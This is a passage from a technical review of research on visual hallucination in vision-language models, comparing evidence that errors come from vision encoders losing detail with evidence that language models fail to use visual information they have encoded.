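Some invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose an image shows a woman and children with a racquet in a street. The true caption scores 0.30 as a whole, and its four nouns score 0.24, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.22. A false caption that adds a car and a chair scores 0.31 as a whole, so the ordinary CLIPScore ranks it higher. But "car" and "chair" score only 0.12 and 0.11 on their own. Averaging each caption's score with the scores of its nouns gives 0.21 for the false caption and 0.25 for the true one.

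The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the three parts of OHD-Caps.

| Method | COCO | Flickr30k | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, whole caption | 22.6 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Original CLIP, caption and nouns | 62.2 | 62.2 | 46.6 |
| CLIP retrained on OHD-Caps, whole caption | 84.0 | 89.2 | 85.2 |

Accuracy nearly tripled, from 22.6% to 62.2%, a gain of 39.6 percentage points (which Oh and Hwang report as 39.6%). Both scores used the same image vectors, so the original score clearly understated how much detail the vectors contained. Even with the new score, accuracy on NoCaps was still below 50%.

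The retrained CLIP's much better results don't show whether the original image vectors lacked information, because retraining changed the text encoder too. Oh and Hwang found that the text vectors of hallucinated captions had changed differently from those of correct captions, which suggests that some of the improvement came from the text encoder. LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so it wouldn't benefit from that part of the improvement. In one experiment, Liu, Ji and colleagues put the retrained CLIP into a vision-language model, and accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains, fell from 85.4% to 81.2%.

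Oh and Hwang also used their score to remove poorly matched captions from LLaVA's projector training data. Keeping the best 70% raised POPE accuracy from 50.6% to 55.5%. This is weak evidence, because guessing would score about 50% and the other four cut-offs gave between 50.1% and 51.8%.

Researchers can use Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams to follow a detail through successive stages of a model. Each diagram has five nodes, with random colours and shapes, so a model can't get the answers from text knowledge. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-VL 8B, named the colour of an arrow correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when asked which way an arrow pointed (53.9%) or whether a path of several arrows connected two nodes (55.9%).

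The researchers probed one image position at a time, in every layer. Node colour, node shape, and the counts of nodes and arrows became easier to read deeper in the encoder, but accuracy on the properties of individual arrows stayed close to the chance threshold throughout. Probe accuracy changed little between the encoder's last layer and the language model's input, so the projector had mostly preserved what the probes could read.

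The encoder may have captured arrow direction in a form that the probes couldn't read well, although the arrow results alone suggest a perception failure. The probes also did poorly on arrow colour, which the model usually got right. The colours were random and could only have come through the encoder, so the encoder must have captured them despite the poor probe results. The team later found that direction was readable at the question's words inside the language model, even though the model answered badly.

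On more realistic flowcharts, probes of the encoder scored above the threshold for every property, while the model's accuracy on arrow direction and on paths was exactly 50%. The threshold is fairly easy to pass, because each layer's score comes from the best image position, and the best of many positions can beat chance by luck. Only results well above the threshold are convincing.

Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the probes find. They replaced the vectors at positions where a probe had succeeded with an uninformative average vector, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random positions. When they did this near the end of the encoder, accuracy fell by 55.7 points more than in the random control for node shape and 32.9 points more for arrow colour, so the model was using information from those positions.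 The difference for arrow direction was only 0.6 points, but the model was already close to guessing, so this result doesn't show whether it used the information.

### Evidence that encoders lose detail

Tong, Liu and colleagues made an influential argument that the encoder is at fault in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). They collected CLIP-blind pairs, which are pairs of images that people can easily tell apart but that CLIP encodes almost identically, and wrote questions about the differences. They traced failures on the resulting benchmark, MMVP, to systematic blind spots in CLIP. Later that year, part of the team extended the diagnosis to a wider set of visual tests.

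Two images encoded "almost identically" may still be distinguishable, since only identical vectors would make them impossible to tell apart. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart (√(2 − 2 × 0.95)). If that gap consistently reflects the difference between the images, a probe or a language model could learn to use it. We also can't infer from the similarity of summary vectors how similar the vectors for individual grid squares are.

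Zhang later ran six newer and older models on MMVP, where guessing between the two options gives 50%.

| Model | Encoder | Accuracy on MMVP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | SigLIP | 51 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen's own | 55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | CLIP | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen's own | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen's own | 75 |

Idefics3 uses SigLIP instead of CLIP but doesn't do clearly better on CLIP-blind pairs than models that use CLIP. However, SigLIP also learned by matching images with text and may share some of CLIP's weaknesses. LLaVA-NeXT scored nine points higher than LLaVA-1.5 with the same type of CLIP encoder, so LLaVA-1.5 had not reached the limit of what CLIP can support. The models differ in other ways, including their training data, and each score comes from 300 questions or fewer. Still, the results suggest that scores on these pairs depend on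 more than CLIP's blind spots.

Jing and colleagues tested CLIP, LLaVA's vision encoder, by checking whether it matched an image to a true statement or a false one. CLIP was right 83.33% to 87.30% of the time on statements about which objects were present, depending on how the researchers chose the false object. It was right only 61.57% of the time on attributes and 60.22% on relations, where guessing gives 50%. The language model did well when it received a written list instead of the image. Based on both results, the team blamed the encoder and the projector's poor alignment of image vectors with text.

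A model built on CLIP can be more accurate than CLIP's own matching. When the false object was chosen at random, the larger LLaVA answered 91.33% of questions correctly, compared with CLIP's 83.33%. When the false object was one that often appears alongside the real ones, LLaVA scored lower than CLIP, 84.33% to 86.00%. Jing and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning partly makes up for CLIP's errors. Another possible explanation is that LLaVA uses details in the grid vectors that are missing from CLIP's summary vector. The tasks also differ, since CLIP compares two statements while LLaVA answers one yes-or-no question.

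The low score on relations could also come from the text encoder. Zhang cites Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), who found that models like CLIP can treat a caption as an unordered bag of words. A text encoder that does this gives "the dog is on the table" and "the table is on the dog" nearly the same vector. CLIP could then fail to pick the right caption even if its image vectors recorded the arrangement.

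Swapping vision encoders avoids using CLIP's text encoder. In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 with each of six encoders. Each test image had a correct caption and a version that GPT-4o-mini had edited to contain one type of hallucination. The model made an error if it assigned a higher probability to the false caption than to the correct one. The table gives the error rates, in percent, for six of the ten hallucination types.

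| Encoder | Object presence | Colour | Counting | Text | Absolute position | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.04 | 4.39 | 7.25 | 9.43 | 11.02 | 10.27 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.21 | 1.67 | 3.76 | 8.36 | 11.19 | 8.41 |
| DINOv2 | 2.81 | 1.11 | 4.16 | 14.29 | 8.09 | 6.99 |
| EVA-02 | 3.47 | 1.98 | 5.50 | 10.24 | 7.23 | 8.93 |
| SAM | 4.47 | 3.03 | 4.97 | 16.17 | 11.19 | 8.93 |
| Vary | 4.96 | 11.50 | 5.64 | 8.36 | 14.11 | 9.82 |

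CLIP did best on object presence, which fits its training on captions that mostly name things. It did worst on six of the ten types, including counting and relative position. Vary, trained to recognize text, tied for the fewest text errors but made about ten times as many colour errors as DINOv2, a network trained for visual detail. A language prior alone can't easily explain why the pattern of errors changes so much with the encoder.

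The error rates are low partly because of how the test works. A caption edited by GPT-4o-mini may read a little less naturally than the original, so a language model might choose the true caption without using the image. Running the test without images would show how often that happens. The differences between encoders also don't prove that the weaker ones lost the detail, because LLaVA's projector and language model have to learn to use each encoder's output, and some encoders may contain the same information in a form that is harder to learn to use.

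Zhang's main experiment is an awkward case, since he takes it as evidence that the encoder is not at fault, but some of his numbers point the other way. He blurred the part of each image that mattered to the question and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed:

visual sensitivity = KL(probabilities with the clean image ‖ probabilities with the blurred image)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Zhang counted a model as insensitive to an image if the value was below 0.05, which allows for a noticeable change. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and the probability of "no" rises from 10% to 20%, the value is about 0.04. By this standard, the six models were insensitive to between 40% and 97% of the images, depending on the model and benchmark.

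Zhang then took 83 images to which Qwen3-VL had been insensitive. For each model, he trained a probe on the vision encoder to tell the blurred versions from the clean ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed for only 2% to 11% of the images. He concludes that the encoders captured the blur but the language models did not use that information.

The gap between these percentages overstates the disconnect. Zhang subtracts the share of answers that changed from the probe's accuracy and gets 0.66 to 0.71. But random guessing between "blurred" and "clean" is already 50% accurate, so a probe that detected nothing would still produce a gap of 0.50 if the model's answers never changed.

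A probe can detect blur from soft edges without any information about what the object is, so detecting blur doesn't show that the encoder captured the answer. Some answers also shouldn't change, since a blurred blue banana is still blue. Lower sensitivity didn't always go with more mistakes. For Qwen3-VL on POPE, the fifth of images with the lowest sensitivity had an error rate of 10.5%, compared with zero for the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, the error rate was 15% for the lowest fifth and 25% for the highest.

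Zhang's comparison group provides evidence that the encoder is partly responsible. On images to which Qwen3-VL had been sensitive, the same kind of probe was right 86% to 91% of the time. So for all six encoders, the blur was harder to detect on the images to which the model had been insensitive, and the probe's error rate was roughly twice as high. The relevant region may simply have been smaller in those images, which would give both the encoder and the language model less visual information. The language models still seem to miss some changes that their encoders capture, but a weaker visual signal probably explains part of their insensitivity.

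### Why the studies disagree

Comparisons within a study are the best guide to how much the type of detail matters, because the method stays the same. Jing and colleagues' CLIP test was right about objects roughly 85% of the time and about attributes and relations roughly 60% of the time. Yoshida and colleagues could read nodes more easily than arrows with their probes. An encoder can therefore record an object's identity or overall colour but record fine texture or the relation between two objects much less clearly. As a result, teams will tend to blame the encoder when they test small differences or spatial relations, and to clear it when they test whether an object is present.

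Small details may disappear before the encoder starts. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, so a number plate 120 pixels wide in a photograph 4,032 pixels wide ends up 10 pixels wide, narrower than one of the encoder's 14-pixel grid squares. No probe can recover the characters after that. Cropping the original photograph around the plate and running the test again would show whether resolution was the problem.

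The strength of the probe matters just as much. Many probes average the vectors from all grid squares first, and this can destroy the link between an object and its properties. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vector for each shape is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. One image contains a red circle and a blue square, and another contains a red square and a blue circle. Their averages are:

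(red + circle + blue + square) / 2 and (red + square + blue + circle) / 2

The averages are identical, so no probe on them can distinguish the images, although the separate vectors make the images easy to distinguish. Real encoders mix information between squares and don't add properties in exactly this way, but the problem still occurs in practice. For 3D objects built from coloured blocks, probes on averaged vectors rarely recover the exact number of blocks of each colour. Probes that can select particular squares, and that have more training examples, do much better on encoders whose full models almost always fail.

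A failed probe doesn't show that a detail is absent, because the signal could be spread over several positions or require a more complicated calculation to read. Yoshida and colleagues make this point about their own linear probes. Before concluding that the encoder missed the detail, a researcher should at least try a probe that can combine several positions and check whether its accuracy is still rising as the training set grows. If several strong probes fail on a detail that people can see in the resized image, it is reasonable to diagnose a perception failure.

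A stronger probe creates the opposite risk, because it may compute the answer itself. The pixels of a photograph contain the colour of the banana and the number of legs on the puma, and a large enough network could learn to extract both from pixels alone. If such a probe succeeds on the encoder's vectors, the information survived encoding, but the encoder may have done little to make it accessible. Success with a simple probe is better evidence that the encoder made the information accessible.

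Even a simple probe has advantages over the language model. It is trained on labelled examples to find a single property. The language model has to work out from the question which of hundreds of image tokens matter, then read them with weights it also uses for every other task. Instruction tuning may never have taught it to look for arrow direction or a fifth leg, so it can miss a detail that a probe reads easily from the same vectors.

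## Tracing visual evidence through the language model

A probe on the vision encoder can't show what happens to the banana's blue colour inside the language model, so several teams have traced a colour or a count through the language model's layers. Most conclude that the visual evidence was present but the model failed to use it. Their results support this for some errors, but several of their measurements would look much the same if the visual signal had been weak.

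### Scoring "blue" and "yellow" at every layer

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues ran the blue banana test on ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 493 recoloured images from Golovanevsky and colleagues' Visual CounterFact.

The researchers applied the logit lens at the last position of the input. At each layer, they gave each of the two competing colours a score:

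score of "blue" at layer ℓ = the largest value of LN(h_ℓ) · W_t over the written forms t of "blue"

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, LN is the rescaling that the model applies before choosing a word, and W_t is the set of output weights for the form t. The forms include "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE", and some begin with a space. In one model, BLIP-2, the pictured colour ranked about 170th among all possible tokens with a single form and about third with six.

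The crossover layer is the first layer where the visual answer's score passes the prior answer's score and stays ahead at the next layer. For example, if the visual answer "blue" scores 6 and the prior answer "yellow" scores 8 at layer 12, but "blue" leads 9 to 8.5 at layer 13 and still leads at layer 14, the crossover layer is 13. The prior answer can still regain the lead later, so the researchers also recorded how often the visual answer was ahead after the last layer.

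| Model | Crossover depth (% of layers) | Visual answer ahead at the end (%) | Failures | Encoding in successes ÷ failures | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 36 | 91 | 59 | 1.01 | 0.946 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40 | 82 | 136 | 1.02 | 0.559 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42 | 91 | 33 | 1.20 | 0.002 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60 | 96 | 22 | 1.00 | 0.916 |
| BLIP-2 | 62 | 92 | 32 | 1.09 | 0.093 |
| InternVL2 8B | 66 | 58 | 212 | 0.96 | 0.049 |
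| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71 | 75 | 137 | 1.02 | 0.347 |
| InternVL2 26B | 37 | 87 | 82 | 0.99 | 0.776 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 52 | 91 | 56 | 0.81 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 57 | 96 | 39 | 0.96 | 0.042 |

An early crossover did not guarantee a good result. The visual answer finished ahead on 96% of images in LLaVA-OneVision but 58% in InternVL2 8B, although the two models crossed over at similar depths. The larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL did much better than the smaller ones.

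These win rates are not the same as accuracy. In a later experiment on 293 of the images, InternVL2 8B scored 83.6% before any intervention, 25 points above its win rate, and the different selection of images is very unlikely to explain that gap. The gap may arise because a model can start its answer with a word like "The", and the colour scores at that position don't determine which colour it will name. Some of InternVL2's 212 "failures" were therefore probably correct answers.

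### Is the visual signal weaker in the failures?

The last two columns of the table come from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' main test. For each image, they measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the original and recoloured versions, three-quarters of the way to the crossover. If the failures were perception failures, this distance should have been smaller than in the successes. In six of the ten models, the difference between successes and failures was not statistically significant. In three of the other four, the distance was larger in the failures. The team concludes that the models encode the colour equally well whether they go on to say "blue" or "yellow".

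LLaVA-1.5 7B is an exception. Its distance was 1.20 times as large in successes as in failures (p = 0.002). Running ten tests makes it more likely that one will have a low p-value by chance, so the usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Only the LLaVA-1.5 7B result passes, and it is in the direction that a perception failure predicts. The 13-billion-parameter version differs in the opposite direction, which makes it hard to generalize from either.

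Several models also had too few failures to rule out a real difference. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, had 22 failures and 471 successes. With groups of those sizes, a difference must be at least about 0.6 standard deviations for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the test could easily miss a moderate weakening of the signal.

Distance is also a crude measure of whether the model encodes the colour. A vector could move far from the "yellow banana" vector because the model has detected something odd, without encoding whether the fruit is blue or purple. The team also trained linear probes, which separated the classes well a tenth of the way through every model and were about equally confident in successes and failures. But the paper's limitations section recommends probes trained on specific attribute labels as a more targeted test, which suggests that these probes learned to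 distinguish recoloured images from originals rather than to identify the colour.

Across the seven smaller models, the success rate correlated strongly with the gap between the two final scores (0.847) but only weakly with encoding strength (0.198). Neither correlation gives the team's view much support. A model succeeds on an image when the final gap favours the visual answer, so the average gap and the success rate are bound to be related. With only seven models, a correlation of 0.198 is compatible with true values from about −0.65 to 0.83. The distances are also hard to compare between models, because Janus-Pro's are 47 times as large as LLaVA-NeXT's.

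### Replacing the image partway through

The team then used activation patching, copying vectors from the model's run on the yellow banana into its run on the blue banana, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis. They did this for 100 images in each of nine models.

Replacing the vectors at every position changed 60% to 84% of answers from the visual answer to the prior answer. Replacing only the last position's vector changed 0% to 1%. Replacing the vectors at the text positions changed 0% to 2%, and replacing those at the image tokens changed 51% to 84%.

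The first result is much less informative than it seems. Once the vectors at every position come from the yellow banana, the remaining layers do the same calculation as if the model had seen the yellow banana all along, at least for the first word of the answer. "Yellow" is then the correct description of the inserted image, and the language prior need not have played any part. The team also notes that no patch changed an answer from the prior to the visual one, but the inserted image never contained the blue.

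Replacing only the image tokens is a better test, because the text positions keep any information they already hold about the blue banana. In most models, this changed almost as many answers as replacing the full sequence, so at that layer the answer still depended on colour information in the image tokens. But in Qwen2-VL 7B it changed only 57 answers, compared with 82 for the full sequence, which suggests that some colour information had already moved to the text positions.

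This also explains why the last position mattered so little. Even if its vector is replaced with one from the yellow banana, later layers can read the blue from the image tokens again. No layers follow the final one, so a patch after it would determine the next word completely. The 0% to 1% figure for the last position therefore applies only to the layers that the team patched.

These results show that the models' answers depend on image tokens, as they should. They don't show why a model called a particular blue banana "yellow", since the patches mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. To explain a failure, a researcher would need to start with a wrong answer and find the smallest change inside the model that corrects it.

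### Steering toward the pictured colour

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues came closer to this with steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors while it runs. They computed the vector d from 200 image pairs:

d = average vector for recoloured images − average vector for originals

They added a multiple of d at every position. A second method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They strengthened 50 features that were more active for recoloured images and weakened 50 that were more active for originals. The table gives each method's accuracy on the other 293 images, and how many answers it corrected and how many it made wrong.

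| Model | Before (%) | Fixed vector (%) | Corrected / spoiled | Sparse autoencoder (%) | Corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 86.0 | 87.4 | 6 / 2 | 88.1 | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 83.6 | 87.0 | 16 / 6 | 87.4 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.4 | 91.8 | 11 / 1 | 90.4 | 8 / 2 |

The largest gain was 3.8 percentage points, for InternVL2, which still got about 37 of the 293 images wrong, down from 48. These results come from the best of five layers in each model, so they may overstate the benefit if the team chose the layer using the same 293 images. The team doesn't report how steering affected answers about the original photographs, where pushing the model towards unusual colours could cause new errors.

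Steering worked best in the early layers. Steering InternVL2 at layer 3 gained 3.4 to 3.8 points, while steering it at the crossover gained at most 0.3. The researchers interpret this to mean that steering must happen before the model resolves the conflict. But adding the difference between recoloured and original images so early amounts to strengthening the visual signal, which would also help a model whose visual signal was too weak.

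### Redrawing the image from the last layer

Another way to test whether the language model still has a detail is to try to redraw the image from the model's vectors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models in *Seeing or Knowing?*, using only the image tokens after the last layer. They trained a connecting network and an image generator on ordinary ImageNet photographs and kept the vision-language model frozen. They then gave the system the vectors for Vo and colleagues' altered animals, such as the five-legged puma.

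Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered count in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, although all three models scored near zero when asked about these animals. In smaller tests with 50 images each, altered colours, sizes and weights survived in 92% to 98% of cases. Fine texture did not survive as well.

A generator trained on ordinary animals would tend to draw the usual number of legs, so the extra leg must have come from the vectors. Vectors after the last layer can't influence the answer, because no later layer uses them. But information about the extra leg had to pass through all the earlier layers to get there, so it was available in those layers.

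The result makes it unlikely that the encoder lost the extra leg in these images, but it doesn't show whether the model counted five legs and still answered four, or never counted them. The generator can redraw each leg in its place even if nothing in the model represents the number five, because people count the legs when they look at the picture.

### When models follow the image against instructions

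Li and colleagues also built WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 altered images with questions that could be answered from either the picture or general knowledge. The questions concern colour, size, number, weight, surroundings, and characteristics. The model gets each question twice, first with an instruction to consider only the image and then with an instruction to ignore it. It passes if it gives a higher probability to the pictured answer the first time and to the usual answer the second.

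Guessing would produce a pass rate of 25%, but six models averaged 14.7%. The researchers also report how often the models obeyed each instruction separately, 45.7% for following the image and 68.9% for ignoring it, so we can work out by subtraction how often they obeyed only one. The second row below comes from a version that replaces the picture with a sentence stating the altered fact.

| Condition | Obeyed both instructions (%) | Followed the image or sentence both times (%) | Followed the prior both times (%) |
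|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 14.7 | 31.0 | 54.2 |
| Written sentence | 43.4 | 30.5 | 26.1 |
| Image, after fine-tuning | 52.7 | 9.8 | 35.7 |

In nearly a third of cases, the models followed the image even when told to ignore it. For example, a model shown a watermelon with a red rind may answer "red" when it should give the usual colour. A weak visual signal can't explain this kind of error. The models tended to follow the image for colour and size, and the prior for number and weight, which fits the earlier contrast between blue strawberries and five-legged pumas.

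Fine-tuning on 1,136 examples about surroundings and characteristics raised the average pass rate to 52.7%. The improvement carried over to colour, where the pass rate reached almost 80%. Li and colleagues also found a single vector that could replace the instruction and make the models favour either the image or the prior, depending on how it was set. It averaged 37.7%, compared with 5.9% for random vectors. Both results suggest that the models had usable evidence about many of these images but lacked a reliable way to control when they used it.

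Counting and weight improved much less. Before fine-tuning, the models passed 60.4% of counting items when a sentence gave the number but 2.8% when they had to get it from the image. The comparison favors text because the sentence states the number outright. Still, if the models had already counted correctly and only needed to learn when to rely on the image, we'd expect the training to help more than it did. In an appendix, the team attributes the differences between tasks to access to the visual evidence rather than to the later decision. This qualifies the paper's main conclusion that the problem lies in how models use evidence they have already encoded.

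### Counts that appear and then disappear

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for the count itself. At every layer, they used a probe, a small network that chose a count from one to nine based on the vector at the last position of the prompt. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs in which the model had counted correctly, then applied them to Vo and colleagues' altered images.

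They considered the true count strongly decodable if a probe gave it a probability above 50% at an intermediate layer, before the usual count became permanently dominant. They accepted only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new ordinary photographs. The true count met this standard in 49.8% of the answers that followed the prior for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

This is some of the most direct evidence for use failures, because the model output "four" even though the number five was readable at the position where it forms its answer.

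That leaves 50.2% and 37.5% of the failures unexplained. The model may never have computed the count, or may have encoded it at other positions. The probes may also have missed the count because they were trained on ordinary scenes, with few examples of high counts (53 photographs with nine objects, compared with 4,505 with one).

Li and colleagues' reconstructions help narrow this down, because they also used Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The altered legs survived in 93.4% of that model's image vectors, but Zhou and colleagues could read the true count in only about half of its failures. Although the image sets differ (Zhou and colleagues also included chess pieces, flags and logos), the two results suggest that the model often encodes the layout of the legs but never turns it into a number, in which case a weaker prior wouldn't be enough to fix those errors.

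The figures of 49.8% and 62.5% may also overestimate how often the true count appears in the failures. The true count is often only one away from the usual one, and a match can occur at any accepted layer, so a probe whose output shifts between four and five could briefly favour five by accident. Counting how often the probes favour three, which is also one away from four, for the same animals would show how much these accidental matches raise the figures.

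Zhou and colleagues next compared 197 pairs of normal and altered images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only 6 of the altered ones. To see where the alteration affected the answer, they took the last position's vector from the altered run and inserted it into the normal run, one layer at a time. They measured the change in this gap:

gap = score of the altered count − score of the usual count

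The middle layers had little effect. The change rose from 0.067 just before layer 27 of 36 to 0.223 just after it, and nearly all of that increase came from the layer's attention step. It reached 0.301 after the last layer. So replacing the last position's vector can affect the answer at a late enough layer, though it did not at the layers that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched.

The final figure, 0.301, is the average difference that the alteration made to the model's output, because a vector inserted after the last layer produces exactly the altered image's scores. This difference multiplies the odds of the altered count by about 1.35 (e^0.301). If a model favours "four" over "five" by 100 to 1, adding a fifth leg reduces that to 74 to 1.

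Training can help the language model make better use of the same visual input. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning on pairs from Vo and colleagues' benchmark, updating only the language model's weights, and accuracy rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. The encoder must have supplied enough information to distinguish many of these images. The model may have memorized some of the answers, though, because its training images came from the benchmark it was tested on.

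Zhou and colleagues also blurred images in seven steps to see which answers stayed the same throughout. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, 28.7% to 48.1% of answers stayed the same, depending on the model, although the strongest blur removed even the outlines of objects. On RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE object questions, the unchanged answers were 93.3% accurate. That is close to the model's 92.7% accuracy on clear images, as one might expect, because an answer that never changes is as accurate on the blurred image as on the clear one. The more useful finding is that many answers don't depend on the detail that blurring removes.

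Models may also attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) compared attention with regions that people had marked as containing the evidence for an answer. Deeper layers attended more to these regions than to the rest of the image, whether or not the answer was correct. This makes a failure to attend to the region a less likely cause of the wrong answers, but a model can attend to a number plate even if the vectors there don't contain enough detail to read it.

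### Attention heads that supply the usual colour

Each layer's attention consists of several units called heads. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that determine whether a model reports an object's pictured colour or its usual one. They showed five models a recoloured object and asked what colour it was either "here" or "usually".

As in Golovanevsky and colleagues' test, the models did well on the first question but often answered the second with the pictured colour. Their accuracy on the second question fell from over 90% with the original images to between 17.7% and 55.7% with recoloured ones.

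The researchers copied each head's output at the last position from one question's run into the other's. They scored the effect like this:

restoration = (gap after copying − gap before) / (gap in the source run − gap before)

Here the gap is the usual colour's score minus the pictured colour's score. A restoration of 1 means the copied output accounts for the whole difference between the two runs, and 0 means it has no effect. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network.

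The team then zeroed the outputs of the heads that promoted the switch between answers. This changed 68% to 96% of answers to the pictured colour when the question was about the usual colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers when the question was about the object in the picture. The authors conclude that these models report what they see by default and need a small set of heads to give the usual answer. They found the same asymmetry on 17 to 33 more unusual images per model, such as a snowplough clearing sand, although it was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

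The study doesn't directly explain hallucinations, because Lietzow and colleagues analyzed only images for which the model had answered both questions correctly. This excluded cases where the model was asked about the blue banana in the picture and answered "yellow". Perhaps that mistake happens when the same heads become active at the wrong time. Removing those heads in cases where the model made this mistake would test the idea.

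The heads may also respond partly to the word "usually". When the team kept the question fixed and varied the image, they found a largely overlapping set of heads. Removing the promoting heads in this set changed 1.8% to 40.6% of answers about the picture. Visual answers were still more robust than prior-based ones, but the gap was smaller for some models.

### Objects that aren't in the picture

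Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied a more typical hallucination, in which a model says that an absent object is present. They used POPE's hardest questions, about objects that often appear alongside the ones in the photograph. In five models, they added enough noise to the image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one attention or feed-forward component at a time:

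indirect effect = gap with the component restored − gap with noise only

The gap is now the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's. Components with a larger effect when the model had answered correctly formed a "grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect when it had hallucinated formed a "hallucination pathway".

In every model, the grounding components' average effect reversed on hallucinated answers, so restoring them pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues infer that language priors had redirected what the components encode, and that visual evidence was not missing or weak in these cases. The reversal doesn't establish this, because restoring a component brings back part of the original run, which in these cases ended in a hallucination. If the encoder had made a cat look like a dog, restoring the components that carry its signal would also push the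 model towards "dog".

Suppression provides better causal evidence. When the researchers scaled down the output of components in the hallucination pathway, hallucinations on held-out questions fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two points. LLaVA's hallucination rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0%. Suppressing randomly chosen components tended to increase hallucinations slightly, so the choice of components mattered. However, part of the benefit may come from a greater tendency to say "no". Fewer false "yes" answers should raise accuracy, so where accuracy stayed level or fell, the model was probably missing more objects that were really there.

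The same suppression reduced false statements about relations by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. It reduced attribute errors in only two models, by 17% and 23%. Liu and colleagues suggest that attribute errors may instead come from imprecise visual features, which would mean that at least some of them originate closer to the encoder.

The researchers also argue that the two pathways come from training, because models with different designs have a similar arrangement. But they studied all five models only after instruction tuning and didn't compare them with earlier versions, so the pathways could have formed during text pretraining, instruction tuning or some other stage.

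## Changing the question and the conversation

In LLaVA and models like it, the vision encoder never receives the question. If the model answers "blue" to "What colour is this banana?" but answers "Why is this banana so yellow?" as if the banana were yellow, the difference must have arisen in the language model. Researchers can therefore test the effect of wording by changing only the text.

A model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question, so researchers should turn this randomness off or ask each question many times. The versions being compared should also differ in only one respect, though this is difficult to achieve. The table shows the main changes researchers have tried. Its examples use an imagined photograph of a kitchen with a blue banana, a price sticker too blurred to read, and no chair.

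| Change | Example | How it could lead to an error |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral question) | "What colour is the banana?" | Through a language prior or missing visual detail |
| Yes-or-no question | "Is the banana yellow?" | The model tends to say "yes" |
| Forced choice | "Is the banana blue or yellow?" | The model favours the option in a certain position |
| False premise | "What colour is the chair?" | The model has to object to the question to be right |
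| Demanding tone | "You must state the price." | The wording discourages an admission that the price is unreadable |
| Long description | "Describe everything in this kitchen." | The model runs out of things it has recognized |
| Earlier mistake | The neutral question, after a reply that called the banana yellow | The model stays consistent with the mistake |

If rewording a question changes the model's answer, that doesn't show that the visual evidence was clear. Like a language prior, a leading question can cause an error because its influence is strong or because the visual evidence only weakly favours "blue". In the second case, either a better encoder or a neutral question could fix the error.

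### Yes-or-no questions and forced choices

A model with a yes-bias says "yes" more often than the image justifies. One simple way to describe this is:

score of "yes" − score of "no" = visual evidence for the object + bias

Suppose the evidence is +2 for a dog that is in the photograph and −2 for a lamp that isn't, and the bias towards "yes" is 3. The totals are 5 and 1, so the model answers "yes" when asked about either object. If the question is "Is this a lamp or a dog?", the bias no longer matters, because the model compares −2 with +2 and picks the dog.

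In a small, informal experiment, LLaVA-1.5 7B was asked whether each of 39 photographs without a lamp contained one, and it answered "yes" every time. When the question offered a choice between a lamp and an object that was in the photograph, the model chose correctly for 38 of the 39 photographs with the options in one order and 37 with the order reversed.

The experiment also used the Jacobian lens. This method estimates which words a slight change to a layer's vector would make more likely in the rest of the reply. At the image tokens, the names of objects in the photographs had a median rank of 16 among 32,000 possible tokens. The absent lamp ranked 111th when the question mentioned it, and absent objects that the question didn't mention ranked 430th. The ordinary logit lens also separated present objects from absent ones.

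The language model therefore had evidence that could distinguish a dog from a lamp, but failed to use it when answering the yes-or-no question. However, the experiment tested one model on 13 kinds of object, and the forced choice was an easier task. One of the two options was always right, so even weak evidence of the dog was enough to choose correctly. The experiment also put the question before the image, so the image tokens could take in information from the word "lamp". This order may have affected the answers in other ways too.

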